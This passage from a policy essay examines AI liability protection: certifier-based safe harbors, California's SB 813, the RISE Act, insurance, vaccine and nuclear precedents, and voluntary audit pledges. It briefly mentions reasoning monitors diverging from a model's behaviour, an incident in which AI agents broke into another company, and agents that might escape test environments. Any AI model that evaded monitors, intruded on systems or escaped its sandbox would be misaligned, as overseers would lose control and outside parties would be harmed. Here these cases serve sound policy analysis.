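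Google's experience suggests responding by measuring the behavior itself and keeping the monitor out of training. A regulator could have people check a random sample of answers against court records, and could change the software that screens the rest. A law could also prohibit developers from penalizing a model's written reasoning, at least while that reasoning remains useful for monitoring. This would be an unusual named safeguard because developers would comply by leaving something out of training.

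But a ban on deliberate penalties wouldn't have prevented this accident. Google found the problem because it could compare the model's solutions with its reasoning at several points in training, and an outside inspector who received only the finished model couldn't have done that. A rule of this kind would therefore also need to require developers to keep records of what they reward and penalize, compare the model's behavior with what its monitors report, and tell the regulator when the two start to differ.

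## Protection from liability in exchange for safety measures

Companies are more likely to accept safeguard rules and inspections if they get something in return. Instead of requiring a safeguard, a legislature can offer some protection from lawsuits to companies that use it, as in the safe harbor Henderson and colleagues proposed. American lawmakers have considered several such offers since 2025, which differ mainly in how much protection a company gets and who decides whether it qualifies.

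### How much protection compliance can earn

At a minimum, compliance can count as evidence that a company was careful. American courts generally treat compliance with government product safety rules this way. A manufacturer can tell the jury that it followed the rules, but the jury may still find the design defective. Texas gives more weight to mandatory federal standards. It presumes that a manufacturer that met them isn't liable, unless the injured person shows that the standards were inadequate or that the manufacturer withheld information from the government.

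A cap on damages limits what a company pays even if it was careless. Michigan once went further and gave drug makers almost complete protection if federal regulators had approved the drug, but its legislature repealed that law in 2023.

The accident model shows how these offers affect a company's incentive to do more than the minimum. The developer in that example could cause a $500 million accident, and it spends $9 million on safety if it expects to pay for all the harm. Suppose it can earn a certificate by spending $4 million on measures that a certifier specifies. The shares of harm in the table are invented, and the last column shows what happens if the certifier's measures do nothing.

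| What the certificate earns | Share of harm the developer pays | Safety spending | Total cost to society | Total cost if the measures don't work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | $9 million | $19 million | $19 million |
| Evidence of care | 80% | $7.9 million | $19.1 million | $19 million |
| Presumption of care | 60% | $6.7 million | $19.7 million | $23.7 million |
| Damages cap of $200 million | 40% | $5.3 million | $21.1 million | $25.1 million |
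| Complete protection | 0% | $4 million | $24 million | $104 million |

With complete protection, the developer stops at $4 million because spending more than the minimum doesn't save it money. The weaker offers leave it a reason to spend more, and they also limit the damage from a bad standard. If the required measures are useless, a fully protected developer buys them anyway and does nothing else. If the certificate would provide only some helpful evidence, the developer skips it and spends its $9 million on safeguards that work.

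Complete protection has an advantage when the standard is right. If the certifier required $9 million of effective measures, the developer would spend the best amount and nobody would have to pay for a trial. The case for complete protection therefore depends heavily on how much one trusts the people who write the standard.

The table probably understates how much extra care a company would take when its certificate is only evidence or a presumption, because it assumes that the certificate alone determines the victims' chance of winning. In a real negligence case, a jury could ask why the company did only the minimum, so doing more would also improve its defense.

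### Dean Ball's private certifiers

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, proposed nearly complete protection from liability for one kind of harm in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government commission would license private organizations to write safety and security standards. Developers could choose whether to join one of these organizations, which would audit them every year. In return, nobody could sue a certified developer under tort law over harm from other people's misuse of its models.

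Ball leaves the standards to the certifiers. He suggests that good safeguards might include checking training data for security problems, making models harder to manipulate, monitoring for illicit requests and letting the government test models before release. A developer would lose its protection for reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct, but not for ordinary carelessness about misuse. Its certifier could also withdraw the protection if the developer broke the rules.

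Under Ball's plan, if a swindler used a certified model to write fraudulent emails, the victims couldn't sue its developer. Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI over a break-in by OpenAI's agents, because Ball excludes harm from a developer's own use of its models. The woman who lost an apartment could probably sue too, since her landlord asked an ordinary question. The Raines' case would be harder to classify. OpenAI has already argued that Adam "misused" ChatGPT, and whether his family had a claim could depend on what that word means.

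Ball compares AI to telephones and electricity. Someone defrauded over the phone can't sue the phone company, and he thinks developers can't pay for everything people do with machine intelligence, just as a power company can't pay for every crime that uses electricity. But a model, unlike a telephone, can write the swindler's script, and its developer can train it to refuse. Ball also acknowledges that the law heavily regulates many of the industries it protects this way. His proposal therefore needs certifiers who can do much of what a regulator does.

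Ball also offers weaker versions. One would protect developers fully only in smaller incidents, for example those with less than $500 million of property damage. Above that amount, developers would get either a presumption of care or no protection. This would reverse the odd incentive in the Illinois bill that OpenAI supported, under which a developer gained protection once an accident became large enough. Under Ball's threshold, a safeguard that reduced the damage from $600 million to $400 million could spare the developer from paying any damages.

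### How California's SB 813 lost its liability shield

California considered a similar plan in SB 813, a bill by state senator Jerry McNerney. Fathom, an organization where Ball was a fellow, sponsored it. The first version went further than Ball's paper. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), it would have given the developer, the deployer and even the user of a certified system a complete defense against claims for personal injury and property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

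The state attorney general would have chosen the certifiers after reviewing their plans. Each plan had to cover dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, manipulation and models that escape human control, and explain which updates to a model would require a new certificate. The attorney general couldn't modify a plan but could revoke a certifier's status if, for example, its methods became obsolete or a system it had certified caused significant harm.

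The committee's staff objected that certified companies would have little reason to look for new dangers. They imagined a company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the victim's family couldn't sue the company or the developer. Worse, a company that wanted to keep its defense would have a reason not to examine the software, because ignorance would help it show that it hadn't intended harm.

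McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a presumption that the developer had been careful. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an injured person could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. The presumption might have changed little in a negligence case, where the injured person already has to prove carelessness.

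The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 offers even less protection. A state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks, but no company has to hire one. Under the law, an audit that follows a standard identified by the state is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The Consumer Attorneys of California had pointed out during the debate that courts could already consider such evidence. So the bill first offered complete protection, then a presumption, and ended up close to the existing rule.

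The agency has until January 2028 to publish its criteria for verifiers, so the law's effect on design is still unknown. That effect could grow if audits become common. BSA, a software industry group, warned that the law might create an expectation that companies need a state-designated verifier even where another method would suit them better. A jury might then ask why a developer had skipped an audit, even though the law makes audits voluntary.

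### Certifiers who compete for clients

A company that pays for its own certificate will be tempted to choose a lenient certifier. The Judiciary Committee's staff warned that certifiers would lower their standards to compete for clients. Fathom added to the concern because it hoped to become a certifier itself and thought only a handful of organizations would qualify.

Credit ratings show that this can happen. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011) that as the rating agency Fitch gained market share, its two larger competitors gave companies more favorable ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting defaults.

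Ball replies that the government could revoke a lax certifier's license, which would remove the protection from every developer it had certified. A careful developer would then avoid lax certifiers, because it could lose its own protection after another client's accident. This is a clever incentive, but the penalty might be too severe for a government to use. If one organization certified most of the leading developers, revoking its license would expose nearly the whole industry to lawsuits over one company's failure, so developers could reasonably expect the government to hesitate.

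Changing how companies choose and pay their auditors may work better. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues tested this with factories in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Normally, each factory hired its own pollution auditor. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

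SB 813 adopts only part of this approach. Verifiers can't accept payment that depends on the result of an assessment, but a developer can still choose who assesses it and decline to hire the same firm again. Assigning assessors at random would also be harder for AI than for factory smoke, because few organizations have the skills to assess AI and some of their staff used to work for the developers.

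### Disclosure under the RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed complete protection that would not require a certifier. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), known as the RISE Act, would make a developer immune from lawsuits over errors its product made while a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, used it to serve a client. In exchange, the developer would have to publish detailed information about the product and explain its known weaknesses to these professionals.

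The required information goes well beyond ordinary instructions and includes the hidden text used to guide a model's behavior, any written principles used in training, and the guidance given to human raters. The developer could redact trade secrets only if they were unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction. Its public description of the product would also have to be at least as rigorous as those of its competitors, so one company's better disclosure could raise the standard for the rest.

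But the bill doesn't require the product to pass any test. Suppose a developer discovers that its hospital software misreads the decimal point in 2% of handwritten prescriptions. It could publish this fault without fixing it. If a doctor relied on a wrong dose, the patient could sue the doctor but not the developer. The bill denies immunity for recklessness and willful misconduct, but the developer could argue that it was guilty of neither because it had openly warned users.

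The better argument for the bill is that doctors would demand safer software because they would be liable for its mistakes and know more than most consumers about the risks. Galasso and Luo found that limits on doctors' liability were associated with fewer patents for medical devices, which is consistent with this argument. The argument is weaker if a hospital chooses the software, or if the doctor is too busy to check every dose.

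A developer would also lose its immunity if it failed to update its documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new fault, and the failure caused someone harm. This encourages prompt warnings, but it also gives developers some reason not to look for faults, because the deadline for a fault starts only when the developer discovers it. The bill would have taken effect in December 2025, but PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* shows that it never got past committee.

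### Insurance as a private regulator

Insurers can set conditions for AI companies without a new law. A policy doesn't protect a company from being sued, but it moves much of the cost to the insurer, which then has a reason to prevent accidents. An insurer could charge a tenant-screening firm less if it checks court records. It could exclude losses caused by agents that hold administrator passwords, or send engineers to test a model before renewing the policy. Trout adds that insurers sometimes pay for safety research or lobby for stricter regulation.

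Insurance can also make a company careless, a problem economists call moral hazard. Suppose an insurer covers the developer's entire $500 million accident for a flat premium of $10 million. The developer has no financial reason to spend anything on safety, and expected harm rises to $100 million. If the insurer instead measured the risk and set the premium equal to the expected harm, the developer would again spend $9 million on safety and pay $10 million for its policy. Insurance therefore improves on liability alone only if the insurer can tell which safeguards work.

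The companies that most need insurance may not want it. For example, a developer with only $125 million spends $4 million on safety and expects to pay $5 million in damages, because it can't lose more than it has. Full insurance would raise its total cost from $9 million to $19 million, so it won't buy that much unless the law, a customer or an investor requires it.

Trout finds that some insurers have enforced safety codes and inspected their customers carefully, while others have underpriced risks to win business or encouraged companies to hide information. He expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that harm strangers, where market pressure is weakest. Its success also depends on the kinds of company and insurer involved and on how many insurers compete.

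Trout therefore proposes a narrow requirement that the few leading developers insure against catastrophes. A single specialized insurer would cover them, ideally a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Developers couldn't satisfy the requirement with a captive, an insurer that a company sets up to cover itself. With no competitor, the mutual couldn't lose customers to a more lenient insurer, and it would benefit from any safety research it paid for. But the companies it was supposed to discipline would own it, and they could use it to keep out a new competitor. Trout prefers this narrow requirement to a broad one covering routine risks, which insurers could satisfy with shallow checks.

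Insurance against AI catastrophes is also hard to price. An insurer can use thousands of conversations to estimate how often a chatbot gives bad refund advice, but nobody has comparable records of catastrophes. The insurer would have to rely on tests and expert judgment, and a large pricing error could bankrupt it just when victims needed the money.

Insurers have been cautious about AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related liabilities. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, began offering generative AI exclusions for general business policies. One of these exclusions removes coverage only for a category of harms that includes defamation, so a company could still have coverage if a chatbot's advice physically injured someone.

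Other insurers have started to sell coverage for these risks. In 2025, Armilla, working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, introduced a policy that can pay when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. This gives a business a reason to measure its system and check whether updates make it less accurate. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a newer product that combines a standard security audit with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is one of the organizations behind it.

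The largest developers' insurance coverage appears small compared with the risks they discuss. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of coverage for new AI risks, although one of its sources said the amount was much lower. A fault in a popular model could cause thousands of losses at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said insurers could afford a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not that many losses from a single developer's mistake.

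### Childhood vaccines and nuclear power

Congress has faced a similar problem in two other industries. By the mid-1980s, lawsuits over side effects had helped drive several vaccine makers out of business in the United States. The price of a dose of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough rose from well under a dollar in 1980 to about $11 in 1986. Ball notes that some manufacturers struggled to get insurance at any price.

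The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 created a compensation program, which the government finances with a tax of 75 cents for each disease a dose prevents. Injured people must apply to the program before they can sue. They don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and for certain injuries they don't have to prove that the vaccine was the cause. Ball cites estimates that about 85% of the program's money goes to victims, compared with roughly half in ordinary tort cases.

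An injured person can reject the program's award and sue, but the Act limits what they can sue over. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the Act bars all claims that a manufacturer should have designed a safer vaccine. Claims about manufacturing mistakes and some claims about warnings can still succeed. The tax doesn't depend on a manufacturer's safety record, so making a safer vaccine doesn't reduce it.

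Manufacturers nevertheless replaced the old whooping cough vaccine in the 1990s with one that caused fewer reactions, though its protection turned out to fade sooner. They did so after federal regulators approved the new vaccine and health officials recommended it. This shows that an industry can adopt a safer design without design lawsuits when a regulator and a major buyer want it. The Food and Drug Administration also examines every vaccine before anyone can sell it, whereas AI developers don't need approval from any American agency to release a new model.

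Amy Finkelstein's *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004) examined how investment in vaccines changed after the 1986 protection and two later policies that increased demand for other vaccines. The three policies were associated with 2.5 times as many clinical trials of new vaccines for the diseases they affected, but Finkelstein found no similar increase in earlier-stage research. Her main estimate combines the three policies, so it doesn't show the effect of protection from lawsuits alone. It also measures trials of new vaccines, which aren't necessarily safer. The study is therefore better evidence that protection can encourage investment than that it encourages safety.

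Nuclear power resembles AI more closely in one respect, since a few companies could cause a disaster costing far more than any ordinary insurance policy would cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped what the industry would have to pay after an accident, and the government at first agreed to cover most of it. Now the industry pays, and the owner of each large reactor carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all such reactors contribute up to about $166 million for each one, for a total of roughly $16 billion. Congress would have to decide what to do about any further losses.

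The cap weakens the incentive to prevent the worst accidents, because the industry would pay only a tenth of the cost of a $160 billion disaster. But the shared payments give each owner a reason to care about the others' safety. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the industry set up an organization that inspects plants and compares their performance, and its ratings can affect what owners pay for insurance. *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 book by the sociologist Joseph Rees, describes this system. The owners also had their own expensive plants to protect, and they created the organization only after the accident had frightened them.

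A similar pool for AI might require each of six leading developers to contribute up to $3 billion after an accident at any of them, making up to $18 billion available to victims. Each company would have a reason to ask how the others isolated their agents during tests. But AI developers compete much more directly than electric utilities, so they would be reluctant to let one another's experts inside, and antitrust law could limit what they discussed. The pool also wouldn't cover an accident caused by a foreign developer or by someone who had altered an open-weight model.

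Both precedents combined liability protection with strong federal regulation. The government could keep a vaccine off the market or shut down a reactor, even if nobody could sue for the full harm. Giving AI developers similar protection now would remove much of the pressure from lawsuits before a comparable regulator existed to apply its own.

### The auditors promised by December 31

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that they also agreed to form internal safety teams and announce a schedule for technical safety controls by the same date. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The promises are voluntary and include no deadline for the auditors to finish their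 work.

The companies first agreed to outside assessments in a White House accord in September. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the administration announced no way to enforce it. Desai, whose firm sells this kind of assessment, points out that the accord doesn't define who may do the work or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire experts to attack its models, while another could pay a consultant to review a few policies that the consultant had helped write.

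The accord doesn't appear to protect companies from lawsuits. OpenAI was already facing a class action over the Hugging Face break-in when Duball's article appeared, and hiring an auditor wouldn't end it. An audit could still help a company show that it had been careful, but California's new law won't strengthen that evidence until the state has identified its standards. Under strict liability, even an excellent audit would help only by preventing accidents.

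An audit could also hurt the company. If the auditor found that an agent could escape from its test environment and the company released it anyway, a victim's lawyers would want the report as evidence. A company that publicly promised an audit and never arranged one might face a claim that it had misled customers. So a developer worried mainly about lawsuits may arrange the audit but choose an auditor who examines very little.
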